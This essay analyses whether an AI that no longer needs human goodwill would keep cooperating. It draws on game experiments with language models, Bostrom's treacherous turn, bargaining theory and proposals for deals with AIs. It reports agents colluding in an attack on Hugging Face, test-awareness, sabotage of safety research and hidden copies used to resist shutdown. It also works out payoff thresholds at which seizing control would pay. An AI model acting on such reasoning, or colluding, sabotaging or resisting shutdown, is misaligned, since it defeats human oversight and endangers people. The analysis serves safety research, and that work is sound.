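Models have also taken losses for one another outside these experiments. Cassel and colleagues describe an incident in which roughly 700 AI agents went outside their assigned work to join an attack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR found that some sacrificed their own task scores to test techniques that would help the others. Commentators disagree about whether this was altruism, a commitment to act as one group, or a habit learned by training together. Whatever the motive, the agents were cooperating against the interests of the people they were supposed to serve.

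### What a staged last round leaves out

Many textbooks cover the prisoner's dilemma, along with the advice to defect in a known last round. A model that defects in that round may be working out its interests or repeating the standard answer. Replacing "cooperate" and "defect" with letters makes the game a little harder to recognise but leaves its payoffs unchanged. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorised answers were less useful in their games because they varied the probability of the game ending and used unfamiliar opponents. But the rule that cooperation should fall as the end becomes more likely is also in the textbooks.

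The language models also played for points they couldn't spend, whereas people in the Osaka experiments played for money. Opus 4.6 gave up 2 points by cooperating with a tit-for-tat player in the last round, but we don't know whether it would have given up anything it cared about. Gemini's defection hurt nobody, because it took points from a computer program.

Small changes in the prompt can outweigh the incentives, as when they raised Claude 3.5's cooperation rate from 37.5% to 100% in the same one-round game. The effect also differs between models. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that describing the task differently in a bluffing game left Claude Haiku's rate of bluffing at about 59% but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 8% to at least 65%. Affonso planned to vary the cover story and the model's stated goal but did not do this at scale, so it is unclear whether Opus would still cooperate in round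 ten if told to earn as many points as possible.

A model may also suspect that it is being tested. Cassel and colleagues found explicit statements of this suspicion in fewer than 1% of their transcripts, but they expect that unspoken suspicion may have influenced the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of being tested "may be more prevalent than we believe".

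Round ten ends the game, but the researchers still read the transcript, and the developer may retrain the model or decide not to release it. A model that recognised this would have a future to protect even after the last move, so it could cooperate in round ten for the same reason Gemini cooperated in round nine.

Suspicion could also make a model defect, if it took the game for an exam in strategic reasoning and expected the examiner to want that answer. Neither Opus's 57% nor Gemini's 0% therefore directly measures what the model would do if it believed that nobody could respond. Experimenters could tell a model that nobody will read its answer, but a model that suspects a test has little reason to believe them.

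## When would an AI that no longer needs human goodwill be in a last round?

Whatever a model did in round ten of these games, its developer could still retrain or delete it. An AI so capable that nobody could do either would lack a reason to cooperate that every model in these experiments had.

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) describes a "treacherous turn" that might happen when an AI no longer needs human goodwill. While the AI is weak, it cooperates, and it cooperates more as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it stops cooperating without warning and pursues its own goals. The argument for this has several steps, and a person can accept some of them and doubt others.

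### Why good behaviour proves little

Gaining resources and avoiding being switched off both help an AI achieve almost any goal. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot would resist being unplugged, because it could then play no more chess, and it would try to break into other machines and copy itself. It would do this even if nobody had given it a desire for power. But Omohundro assumes that the robot takes whatever action best serves its goal, however drastic, and it isn't obvious that today's language models choose this way.

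While people can still switch an AI off or retrain it, behaving well serves its goals, so a selfish AI that understands its position will behave much like one that cares about people. If people later lose that power, the selfish AI no longer has this reason to behave well, while the caring one continues as before.

Suppose people think an AI is equally likely to be caring or selfish, and both kinds would pass every test. After a thousand passes, the chance that it is caring is still 50%. A selfish AI that fails half its tests is easier to catch, because after ten passes in a row, an AI is about a thousand times less likely to be that kind than to be caring. Testing can therefore remove selfish AIs that make mistakes and leave the competent ones.

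Bostrom describes how misleading the resulting trend could be: "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". The adults in Osaka showed a mild human version of this. The more able ones cooperated more than the others in the longer game, which had an uncertain end, but less than the others when they knew there were exactly two rounds. Someone who had watched only the longer game would have made the wrong prediction about the two-round game.

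Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), emphasise that engineers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to overpower them, but the methods have to work on AIs strong enough to do so. The case for expecting disaster also depends on their separate argument that training is likely to give an AI goals nobody intended. The treacherous turn explains why good behaviour might not reveal bad goals, but gives no reason to think an AI has them.

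An AI can turn on people without having deceived them first. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI has the goal of making its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being useful and pleasant. Later it becomes intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. The AI was not pretending to be helpful before then, so a test for hidden plans would have found nothing.

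The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that the AI will judge its own strength correctly. An AI that overestimated itself might try to take control too early and fail. That would warn people that something was wrong with that AI, although its successors might be better at waiting.

### A last round without a date

In the laboratory, a last round comes at a particular time. An AI could reach the equivalent of one when its future no longer depends on how people respond, even if it might go on dealing with them for years.

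Suppose an AI earns 3 units in each period in which it cooperates with people, and the chance of another period, δ, is 0.9. Cooperation is then worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. The AI could instead try to seize control, which yields 100 with probability p and nothing otherwise. If p stays the same over time, cooperating is at least as good as long as 100p ≤ 30, or

p ≤ 0.3.

The AI expects the same future in every period, so its calculation is the same in period 1,000 as in period one, and there is no last period from which to reason backward. But if p rises to 0.5 and stays there, seizing control is worth 50 and the AI does better to stop cooperating, even though its expected future with people is no shorter than before.

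The threshold depends heavily on the numbers.

| Situation | Value of cooperating | Value of success | Value of failure | Highest p at which cooperation pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30 | 100 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Cooperation earns 6 a period | 60 | 100 | 0 | 0.60 |
| δ is 0.6 | 7.5 | 100 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Control is worth more | 30 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| The AI survives a failed attempt | 30 | 100 | 15 | 0.18 |
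| The AI has little use for control | 30 | 25 | 0 | 1 |

The Alignment Forum page *Treacherous Turn* distinguishes being able to take things by force from being able to resist shutdown. An AI might become able to resist shutdown first, for example by hiding copies of itself. It would still depend on people for much of what it wanted, but it would lose less if it tried force and failed, which lowers the threshold from 0.30 to 0.18.

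Greater patience does not necessarily favor cooperation, because control would normally bring gains every period. If δ rises to 0.99, cooperation is worth 300, which beats a single prize of 100. But if control brings 10 units a period, its value also rises, from 100 when δ is 0.9 to 1,000 when δ is 0.99. The AI therefore needs the same 0.3 chance of success in both cases. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* describes a far more extreme case, in which an AI can use a person's resources so much better than the person can that a one-in-fifty-thousand chance of success is enough. A longer future would make it accept even worse odds.

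An AI with modest wants would have no reason to seize control, whatever its chances of success. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) doubts that companies would settle for such an AI, because AIs that pursue their tasks more relentlessly can solve harder problems and earn more money. He also points out that we can't infer much from people who seem unambitious, since nobody has ever offered them the universe. Likewise, we can't infer much from an AI that seems unambitious but has never had a realistic chance of taking control.

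### Waiting for better odds

An AI that expects to grow stronger may keep cooperating well above the threshold. Say that p is 0.5 now. If the AI waits one period, it earns 3 units and can then try with probability p′, so waiting is better when

3 + 0.9 × 100p′ > 50,

which means that p′ must be above about 0.52. An AI whose chance of success was rising by three percentage points a period would therefore wait, although seizing control would already be worth more to it than cooperating forever.

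Expecting to become stronger can also change why an AI cooperates early on. If p is 0.2 now but will be 0.9 in five periods, cooperating for five periods and then trying to seize control is worth about 65, compared with 30 for cooperating forever and 20 for trying to seize control immediately. During those five periods, nobody could tell this AI from one that meant to cooperate indefinitely. Gemini 3 Pro's play in Affonso's games was similar in this respect, since it cooperated about as often as Claude Opus 4.6 in round nine and never in round ten.

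If an AI thinks there is a 40% chance each period that its developer will retire it, δ is 0.6, and it should gamble as soon as p exceeds 0.075, odds that a secure AI would refuse. A weak AI with a short future could therefore be more inclined to defect than a stronger one with a long future, although its attempts would usually fail.

According to Bostrom, an AI may not mind being replaced if it expects its successor to have similar goals and carry on its work. It might even malfunction in a way that persuades the engineers they have learned how to make the next system safe. The future that matters here is therefore that of the AI's goals, which may continue after the AI itself is replaced.

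### Promises between unequal powers

People who see an AI growing stronger can also look ahead. Political scientists have studied this problem between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when some settlement would leave both sides better off than a costly war. One of his answers is that a rising state cannot commit to honouring a settlement after it becomes stronger. Robert Powell developed this idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), arguing that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down even when both sides know all the facts.

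Suppose people and an AI divide 100 units in each of two periods. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on and each side loses 20 units. People would have a 90% chance of winning a fight in the first period but only a 10% chance in the second.

People can expect 0.9 × 200 − 20 = 160 if they fight immediately. If they wait, they can get at most 100 in the first period. In the second, the AI could expect 0.9 × 100 − 20 = 70 from a fight, so it will leave them no more than 30. Waiting therefore gets them at most 130, so they do better by fighting immediately.

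Both sides would prefer a peaceful split, with 165 units for people and 35 for the AI, to an early fight, from which the AI can expect nothing. But that split requires the AI to leave people 65 units in the second period, when it could get more by fighting. A selfish AI would break a promise to do so, and people who cannot tell a selfish AI from an honest one may attack both.

An AI that foresees this has a reason to hide how fast it is growing, or to act before people do. Each side's fear can then give the other good reason to be afraid. The teams in Kagel and McGee's experiment reasoned similarly when they tried to defect one round before their opponents. A known last round prompted this reasoning in their games, but here an expected change in power is enough.

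If power shifts more slowly, people may have no reason to fight. If the AI's chance of winning in the second period were 40% instead of 90%, it could expect only 20 from a fight, so people could keep up to 80. Waiting would then bring them as much as 180, compared with 160 from fighting. People would also have more time to notice an AI that tried to take control too soon.

However, many small shifts can add up to the same large shift. People might accept each change because resisting it would do them more harm than good, and reach the decisive moment without having had a good occasion to object. A gradual shift makes an early conflict less likely, but it gives a selfish AI no new reason to cooperate at the end.

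An AI might be able to make promises in a way that states cannot. Omohundro, crediting Carl Shulman, notes that an agent could change its own goals so that it valued retaliation for its own sake, then reveal the change to deter attackers. In principle, an AI could similarly give itself a desire to keep its word. People could rely on this only if they could check that the change was real and that the AI would not later undo it.

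### What Hobbes and Hume expected of the strong

People asked why a strong party should keep its word long before AI existed. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes describes a character he calls the Foole, who claims that breaking an agreement can be reasonable when it benefits the person who breaks it. Hobbes replies that nobody can survive alone without a government to protect them, so everyone needs allies. He argues that someone who openly breaks agreements can keep allies only if they misjudge him, and that it is foolish to stake one's life on such mistakes.

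Hobbes's reply is close to the reasoning behind cooperation in a repeated game, with exclusion as the punishment. It also depends on his claim earlier in the book that people are equal enough for the weakest to kill the strongest, by trickery or by joining with others. An AI past the decisive moment would not need human allies, so Hobbes's reply would give it no reason to keep its agreements with people.

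David Hume considered such inequality in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined creatures who lived among us and could reason, but were too weak ever to make us feel their resentment. He thought that common humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but that rules of justice and property would not apply between us. The relationship would be "absolute command on the one side, and servile obedience on the other", with only our compassion and kindness to restrain us.

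Hume thus gives the weak some hope of good treatment, but it depends entirely on the motives of the strong. Instrumental reciprocity does not protect the weak, because they cannot reward good treatment or punish bad. An AI that no longer needed human goodwill would need something like compassion, or a commitment to fairness that did not depend on equal power, to treat humans well.

He also observed that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans had tempted them to imagine themselves in this position, and to throw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. A stronger party can underestimate how much it needs the weaker one. The abler students in Germany made a milder version of this mistake when they could see that their partner had a lower test score. Their partners could retaliate, and the students learned to cooperate again.

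### Which experiment comes closest?

The known last round of a repeated game resembles the AI's situation because the players have a history of cooperation but no future to protect. But in such a game both players usually know the round is the last, and both can still act. When an AI no longer needs human goodwill, perhaps only the AI would know, and people would have no effective move left. A one-shot prisoner's dilemma also gives both players a move, and it leaves out the history of cooperation.

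The dictator game captures the imbalance of power, since the recipient has to accept whatever the dictator decides. In several of the experiments described earlier, better reasoners gave less as dictators. But the dictator is dividing money from the experimenter with a stranger who has done nothing to earn kindness or resentment.

An AI that no longer needs human goodwill may be most like the second mover in the truck drivers' game, who decided how much to return to someone who had trusted him and could no longer respond. People who give an AI money, computers and authority are much like the trainee who sent the $5. Smarter second movers returned slightly more. This is some reason to doubt that intelligence makes an agent exploit the powerless, but the effect was far too small to rely on.

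None of these games gives one player lasting control over the other. The truck driver who kept the money still had to work with his colleagues, and the player in the dictator game still had to live under laws. An AI that had gained lasting control over humans would face no such limits, and the stakes would be much larger.

### Would people still be worth trading with?

An AI that could take whatever it wanted might still prefer to trade. Economists have a good argument, comparative advantage, for expecting trade between very unequal partners. Yudkowsky explains it with two imaginary countries.

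| Hours needed | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To have 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To have 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia is better than Sylvania at making both hotdogs and buns. But in the time it takes to make one hotdog, Freedonia can make 2.25 buns, while Sylvania can make only 1.5. Both countries therefore save time if Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs. Similarly, an AI that was better than people at everything could still gain by leaving them the tasks where its advantage was smallest.

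The calculation compares trade with no contact and leaves out the possibility that Freedonia could take Sylvania's land. Suppose a worker produces 2 units a year for an AI, and the land and energy that keep the worker alive would produce 5 if the AI used them itself. The AI gains more from trading than from leaving the worker alone, but it gains most from taking the land and energy. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* makes this point about force, and *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that a worker's market wage may not be enough to live on. Horses lost their jobs when cars arrived, although there must have been some tasks at which their disadvantage was smallest.

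An AI might not leave Earth alone just because it could use the rest of the solar system, though some people hope it would. Yudkowsky calculates that Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so sparing that light would be like a man with $170 billion giving away $77. The man could easily afford it, but that doesn't mean he would do it unless he cared about what the money was for. By the same reasoning, even slight concern for people might be enough for an AI to spare them if it had to give up so little.

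Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, argues in *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023) that an AI could trade with people. Ants could do many useful jobs, such as cleaning places that people can't reach. She thinks we don't trade with them mainly because we can't talk to them, whereas an AI could talk to us. A participant in the online discussion *Comparative advantage and AI* gives another example. Mosquitoes and people would both gain if people supplied stored blood and mosquitoes stopped biting, but nobody can make that agreement with a mosquito.

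Grace's argument removes one obstacle to trade, but people still cannot be sure that their work will be worth more to an AI than the resources they use, however well the two sides communicate.

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) models an AI that people cannot punish. It has no concern for human welfare and has a use for zinc, which people own. If the AI meets people only once and they have already produced the zinc, it steals everything. If it expects to deal with them again, it may take only part, because people who lose everything will produce less in future.

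Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything now, T what it gets each period by taking only part, and s what it gets in each later period after taking everything. Taking part is at least as good when

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 1, δ must be at least 4/9. The condition has the same form as the one for grim trigger, but here the AI loses future income because it has ruined its source, not because people choose to punish it. Thompson expects a digital mind with no natural lifespan to be patient enough to avoid this, and warns that making AIs short-sighted for safety could backfire.

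The result depends on people remaining useful. If the AI could replace them with machines and still get 8 units a period after taking everything, s would be larger than T and the AI would not hold back, however patient it was. Thompson recognises that the AI must value human output and uses comparative advantage to explain why it would. The critics' objection therefore applies to this model too. Even when the model works and the AI holds back, it in effect taxes people and gives them nothing in return.

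In the case Thompson considers bleakest, the AI has only one chance to take the zinc, so it has no future income to protect. Even then, if people have not yet produced the zinc, they can refuse to make more than they need for themselves. A sufficiently patient AI then pays in advance, because it cannot steal zinc that has not been made. This would work only if people could hold out and the AI could find no cheaper way to get the zinc, including forcing them to make it.

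### If there are many AIs

A last round might never come if no single AI can overpower everyone else. In Thompson's model, people can leave an AI's territory for that of a rival that takes less from them, and the risk of losing them gives each AI a reason to restrain itself. This works only if people are able to leave and the AIs don't agree to divide what they take.

Rivals could also make it harder to seize control. Suppose control is worth 1,000, but five AIs have to join in and would share it equally. Each would get 200 if they succeeded, and each can earn 30 by cooperating with people, so joining is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 15%. If each AI independently has a 60% chance of joining, all five join only about 8% of the time, so they do better by cooperating with people.

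Copies of one model may not decide independently. If all five would make the same decision, the chance that they all join is 60%, and the attempt is worthwhile. So the number of AIs matters less than how differently they think. The roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face are a warning that AIs may cooperate with one another at people's expense.

Hobbes's answer to the Foole could regain some force here, because an AI that betrayed people might lose the trust of other AIs, which it might need as allies. But that would happen only if those AIs took its treatment of people as a sign of how it would treat them. Cassel and colleagues found that Claude shared more readily with models labelled as Claude, so an AI could plausibly treat its own kind well and everyone else badly.

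### Why the risk is low for now

Today's AIs are probably far from the decisive moment. In its *Risk Report* of August 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, those with harmful goals or tendencies, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the conclusion was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

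In terms of the worked example, the reviewers were more confident that p was small than that the models would cooperate if p were large. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

This kind of reassurance lasts only while AI abilities remain limited. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument, that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale." In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger of AI speeding up its own development, the reviewers agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk. But they thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

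Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. People may therefore struggle to tell how close an AI is to no longer needing them, and the AI may have reasons not to help them find out.

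## What could keep an AI cooperating after that point?

An AI may be as unsure as people are about whether it still needs them. It can't rehearse a takeover to see whether it would work, and an apparently unguarded chance to seize control could be a test by its developer. While it has these doubts, it has something to lose by turning against people.

### Doubt about whether the moment has come

Suppose an AI already gets most of what it wants, and its future is worth 100 if it goes on cooperating. If it stops, and it really is beyond anyone's control, its future is worth 102, because it can also use what it would have left to people. If it is wrong about being beyond control, people shut it down and it gets nothing. Let ε be the chance that it is wrong. Cooperating is at least as good when

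100 ≥ (1 − ε) × 102,

so ε must be at least 2/102. A doubt of about 2% is enough to keep this AI cooperating, but the doubt it needs rises quickly with the prize.

| Value of the future if betrayal succeeds | Doubt needed to sustain cooperation |
|---|---|
| 102 | 2% |
| 150 | 33% |
| 200 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

Doubt about whether it would succeed protects people best from an AI that has little left to gain. An AI that already controlled the rest of the solar system would gain almost nothing by taking Earth's sunlight too, so almost any doubt would restrain it, unless it also feared that people might build a rival. An AI confined to a data centre, with the whole solar system to gain, would hold back only if it were nearly certain to fail.

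The experiments with people give this mechanism some support, since more able players in Osaka cooperated more when the game ended at random. But many of the people who played against Duffy and colleagues' computer gambled on when the game would end, and on average they did worse as a result. An AI could misjudge its position in the same way.

The AI's doubt could also fade as it learns more about its situation. If ε starts at 50% and halves every year, it drops below 2% after five years. The doubt would then give people time by delaying a betrayal, but it wouldn't prevent one.

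An AI that suspects its whole world is fake might still decide that it may as well act as though the world is roughly what it seems. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, an online essay about bargaining with AIs, argues that if people can deceive an AI that thoroughly, nothing the AI does will improve its position.

That reasoning works for a fake world in which the AI's choices change nothing, but not for a test, because the developer may retrain or delete an AI that fails. Suppose an AI puts a 90% chance on its opportunity being real, 9% on a fake world where its choices are pointless, and 1% on a test. Once it ignores the pointless case, the chance of a test is 1 in 91, or about 1.1%. That is still enough to deter it from a betrayal that would raise the value of its future by 1%.

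### What would other AIs conclude?

An AI certain of its power over people might still care how other AIs would react to how it treats people. Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, argues this in *The case for AI property rights* (2026). If AIs own property, each relies on the others to respect it. A group of AIs that robbed people would show every other AI that the strong may take from the weak, and any AI that expected to be weak one day would have reason to worry.

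Assadi compares this with Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it all. He thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would then feel their property was safe, although he accepts that other Americans also care about Alaskans.

In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an interview with Daniel Filan, Assadi gave Russia after 1917 as an example of what mass seizure of property does to an economy. Industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures can't account for the whole collapse. The Bolsheviks also took property from people whose work the economy needed, and the economy may not need people's work in a world run by AIs.

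Filan pressed this last point, arguing that AIs could agree to rob only those who produce nothing, which would give the productive ones no cause for alarm. Assadi replied that AIs will become obsolete too. An AI that works today may live off its savings once better models replace it, and it would then be in the same position as the people it had helped to rob.

Even a slight fear of being robbed later could be enough. Suppose an AI owns property worth 1,000 and its share from robbing people would be 20. If taking that share raises its own chance of being robbed later by more than two percentage points, it does better to leave people alone. But it has to believe that its own choice affects that risk. If the other AIs are going to rob people anyway, holding back doesn't protect its property, so the AIs would need some way to punish the first ones to try.

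A harder problem is that AIs could respect one another's property but not humans'. White Americans enforced one another's property rights for generations while holding Black people as slaves. Assadi answers that AIs will differ greatly from one another and will work in organisations alongside people, so the division between AIs and humans need not be the obvious one. He adds that denying AIs any rights would make it more obvious. His answer is plausible if AIs spread through the economy gradually, but Claude's preference for models labelled as Claude suggests that an AI can easily find a group to favour.

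Assadi concedes that the argument fails if a single AI outgrows everyone else, since it would have no other AIs to alarm. He put the chance of runaway software progress that might produce such an AI at 5–10%. He also accepts that colonists in nineteenth-century Tasmania probably gained by taking everything from the people living there, who had far weaker technology and shared no legal system with them.

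### Could the law bind both sides?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue people who wrong them. At present, a company owns its AI and can shut it down or retrain it if it has unwanted goals, which gives each side a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

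A legal right not to be shut down would do little to change this, they argue, because people would give something up by granting it and would be tempted to withdraw it later. Trade, by contrast, benefits both sides. An AI might design a vaccine, for example, in return for computing power to use as it liked. If each trade brings each side 3 units, 1,667 trades are worth more than the 5,000 units from a successful surprise attack.

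This calculation leaves out the chance that trade will stop. If δ is the chance of another trade after each one, trading is worth 3/(1 − δ), and δ has to be at least 0.9994 for trading to match the attack. This is easier to satisfy when trades are frequent. With 1,000 trades a year, the relationship needs only about a 55% chance of lasting another year.

A more troublesome assumption in the model is that an attacker finishes with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned from trade. Salib and Goldstein's appendix has a smaller version with three rounds, in which trading earns each side 4 a round and a surprise attack leaves the attacker with 10. Trading throughout earns 12, so neither side attacks. But if an AI could keep the 8 it had earned in the first two rounds, it could attack in the third and finish with 18. Attacking would stop being worthwhile only if the war destroyed at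 least three-quarters of those earlier earnings.

Past trade does not restrain an attacker that can keep most of what it has earned. Future trade has to be worth more than an attack at every point, so a known last round would undo the cooperation. Salib and Goldstein say their result needs a game with no fixed end. The result also needs trust, because a side that expects an attack does best to attack. An AI that thought people equally likely to attack or to trade would need the trade to be worth 6,000, which takes 2,000 exchanges.

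There is evidence that trade makes groups less violent. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with one another have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But all these people lived under enforceable laws, so the findings are little evidence of how an AI would behave if no one could enforce the law against it.

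Courts can make a buyer pay for a vaccine, but they can't enforce an AI's promise not to overthrow them. Salib and Goldstein recognise that if an AI broke that promise, there might be no court left to sue in, and perhaps nobody to bring the case. They hope that many small contracts will make the promise unnecessary by giving the AI more to gain from peace than from conquest. They accept that this fails for an AI that could win with trivial losses and had no use for human work.

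They reply that an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to fit that description. Even an unreliable off-switch would help. If it worked 20% of the time, a surprise attack would be worth 4,000 instead of 5,000, and 1,334 trades would outweigh it. People could also prepare to destroy advanced chip production in an emergency, which would hurt an AI more than it hurt them. If such measures work, they delay the decisive moment, but they give an AI that has passed it no further reason to cooperate.

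Legal rights could also bring that moment closer, since an AI with money could buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight and would not give them a right to privacy or a right to copy themselves. They argue that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so at worst rights would delay the conflict. But they acknowledge that people might have some chance of winning an early conflict and none of winning a later one.

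### Deals with AIs that are still weak

A group at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes bargaining with AIs before they become that strong. In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris consider an AI that secretly works against its developer but has less than a 1% chance of gaining lasting influence. It can expect a more capable AI, probably with different goals, to replace it, so it shares people's interest in stopping its successor from taking over.

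The developer would give money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal its real goals, stop sabotaging safety research and report any security holes it knew about. Most of the money would stay invested until people could judge whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

In *Linkpost* (2025), a short summary of the proposal, Shlegeris says AIs powerful enough to take over probably wouldn't want such a deal. An example from Lukas Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (2025) helps explain why. Suppose people sincerely offer an AI half of all future resources, but there is only a 50% chance that they will follow through, and the AI discounts the offer by another half because it can't trust the evidence it sees. If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, the offer is worth 12.5% of everything to it, which is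 enough to prevent a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success. But with the same discounts, even an offer of everything would be worth only 25%, and an AI with a 30% chance of success would turn it down.

An AI that is easier to satisfy would be easier to deter. In another of Finnveden's examples, half of what an AI values takes few resources to provide, and the other half grows with every resource it gains. If the AI can count on people to provide the first half, it will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 50%. Even this AI has no reason to accept such an offer once success is nearly certain.

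Each side also has to trust the other. The foundation is meant to solve this for the AI, which would have to trust the trustees rather than the company that might want to retrain it. People need something in return that they can check. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours evidence they can verify immediately, such as an AI showing them code it has secretly made insecure. Among the things people might buy, the paper gives the lowest expected value to a promise not to take over, because the AI could reveal some of its plans and hold others back.

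Redwood Research is more hopeful, since an AI with money in the foundation would have a stake in people remaining in control. That stake gives the AI a good reason to keep a promise while the trustees can withhold the money, but after the decisive moment the AI could take the money itself. Unless other AIs were willing and able to defend the agreement, it would then hold only if the AI still wanted to keep it.

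According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish tested a small deal with an existing AI model, Claude 3 Opus. They let it object to tasks and, in some cases, offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude accepted more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. But the money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to raise its objection directly with Fish, who works on AI welfare at Anthropic. The effect may have come from having the objection heard, in which case payment would be a poor guide to what keeps Claude cooperating.

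Frequent testing makes such offers harder to believe. The same doubt that might stop an AI from seizing control could lead it to dismiss a real deal as another trick. Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton have suggested that developers attach a credible "honest" tag to genuine offers and compensate AIs that they deceive in tests. Developers could still run deceptive tests, as long as they never attached the tag to a false offer.

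Finnveden roughly estimates that an ambitious programme, in which a leading company promised 10% of its shares to AIs, would lower the risk of an AI takeover by about 0.14 percentage points, but warns against taking the figure at face value. It is the product of several guesses, including a 20% chance that AIs have hidden goals of the relevant kind.

### A disposition that others can see

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to show in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a self-interested agent has reason to become the kind of agent who keeps agreements. A "straightforward maximiser" breaks an agreement whenever doing so pays. A "constrained maximiser" keeps agreements with others who are likely to keep theirs, even when cheating would earn more. If people can tell the two apart, they will offer agreements only to the constrained maximiser.

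Constrained players can do better than straightforward ones without being perfect judges of whom to trust. Suppose half of all players are constrained and the payoffs are those of the Osaka experiment. Two constrained players recognise each other 80% of the time and earn 75 points each. A straightforward player fools a constrained one 20% of the time, earning 100 and leaving the victim with 10. In all other cases, both players defect and earn 45. The constrained players then average 53.5 points and the straightforward ones 50.5. If the straightforward players fool them 40% of the time instead, the constrained players average 50 and the straightforward ones 56.

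A player who cooperates only to protect a reputation will defect in the last round. Gauthier's constrained maximiser will still cooperate, because others chose to deal with her for her disposition to cooperate even then. People would want the same disposition in an AI that no longer needed them.

However, an AI benefits from having the disposition only while people are deciding whether to trust it. If it can change its own dispositions, it could drop this one after the decisive moment. People would need to know beforehand that the disposition was real and that the AI couldn't, or wouldn't, remove it. Assadi doubts that AIs could prove this even to one another by sharing their code, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. Filan points out that researchers can at least record what an AI was trained on and inspect all its artificial neurons, which they can't do with a person.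 An AI could one day be easier to understand than any human partner, but people can't yet interpret one well enough to rely on what they find.

In Gauthier's theory, a constrained maximiser keeps agreements that leave her better off than she would be without them. Gauthier also accepted that morality on this basis does not cover those who have nothing to offer. An AI that cooperated on this basis would have no reason to make new agreements with people who had become useless to it.

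An AI might keep cooperating to honour a promise it made earlier. Gauthier later argued that an agent should honour a promise as long as she still does better than if she had never made it. Suppose people gave an AI money and computers only because it had promised them a share of whatever it gained. If it could never have become powerful without their help, it would be better off keeping the promise than if there had been no deal. By Gauthier's standard it should hand over the share, though a straightforward maximiser would keep everything.

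### Cooperation valued for itself

An AI that cared about treating people well, or about keeping its word, wouldn't need an outside reason to keep cooperating. Some people seem to have such motives, including the resilient cooperators in Mao and colleagues' experiment and the truck drivers who repaid strangers. Claude Opus 4.6's last-round play may be another example.

AIs could acquire such motives from human writing. Finnveden suggests they may learn that it is wrong to deceive and disempower someone who has sincerely offered to cooperate. They may also learn that someone treated as property may plot against the owner. If so, how people treat AIs before the decisive moment could affect which principle an AI thinks applies.

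Such values might not last. An AI could change its mind as it learned more, or decide that its duties to partners didn't extend to people. But an AI that values cooperation has a reason to protect that value, just as a selfish AI has a reason to protect its goals. It would want to avoid becoming an AI that betrayed people, and might ask for help if it noticed itself changing. This requires the value to be firmly in place before the AI can rewrite itself.

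An AI might also cooperate because it treats its own choice as evidence of what similar minds elsewhere will choose. Redwood Research notes that this reasoning, called superrationality, depends on controversial philosophical assumptions.

### What would reveal the motive?

As long as people can shut an AI down, it will behave the same way almost all the time, whether it cares about them, keeps its promises or is waiting for a chance to stop cooperating.

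Redwood Research imagines how this could go wrong in 2028. An AI that would like to seize power mostly does what its developer asks, but occasionally sabotages research that might expose it, in areas where poor work is hard to recognise. Its developer doesn't know whether it is scheming, and later that year deploys a more capable successor, which takes over.

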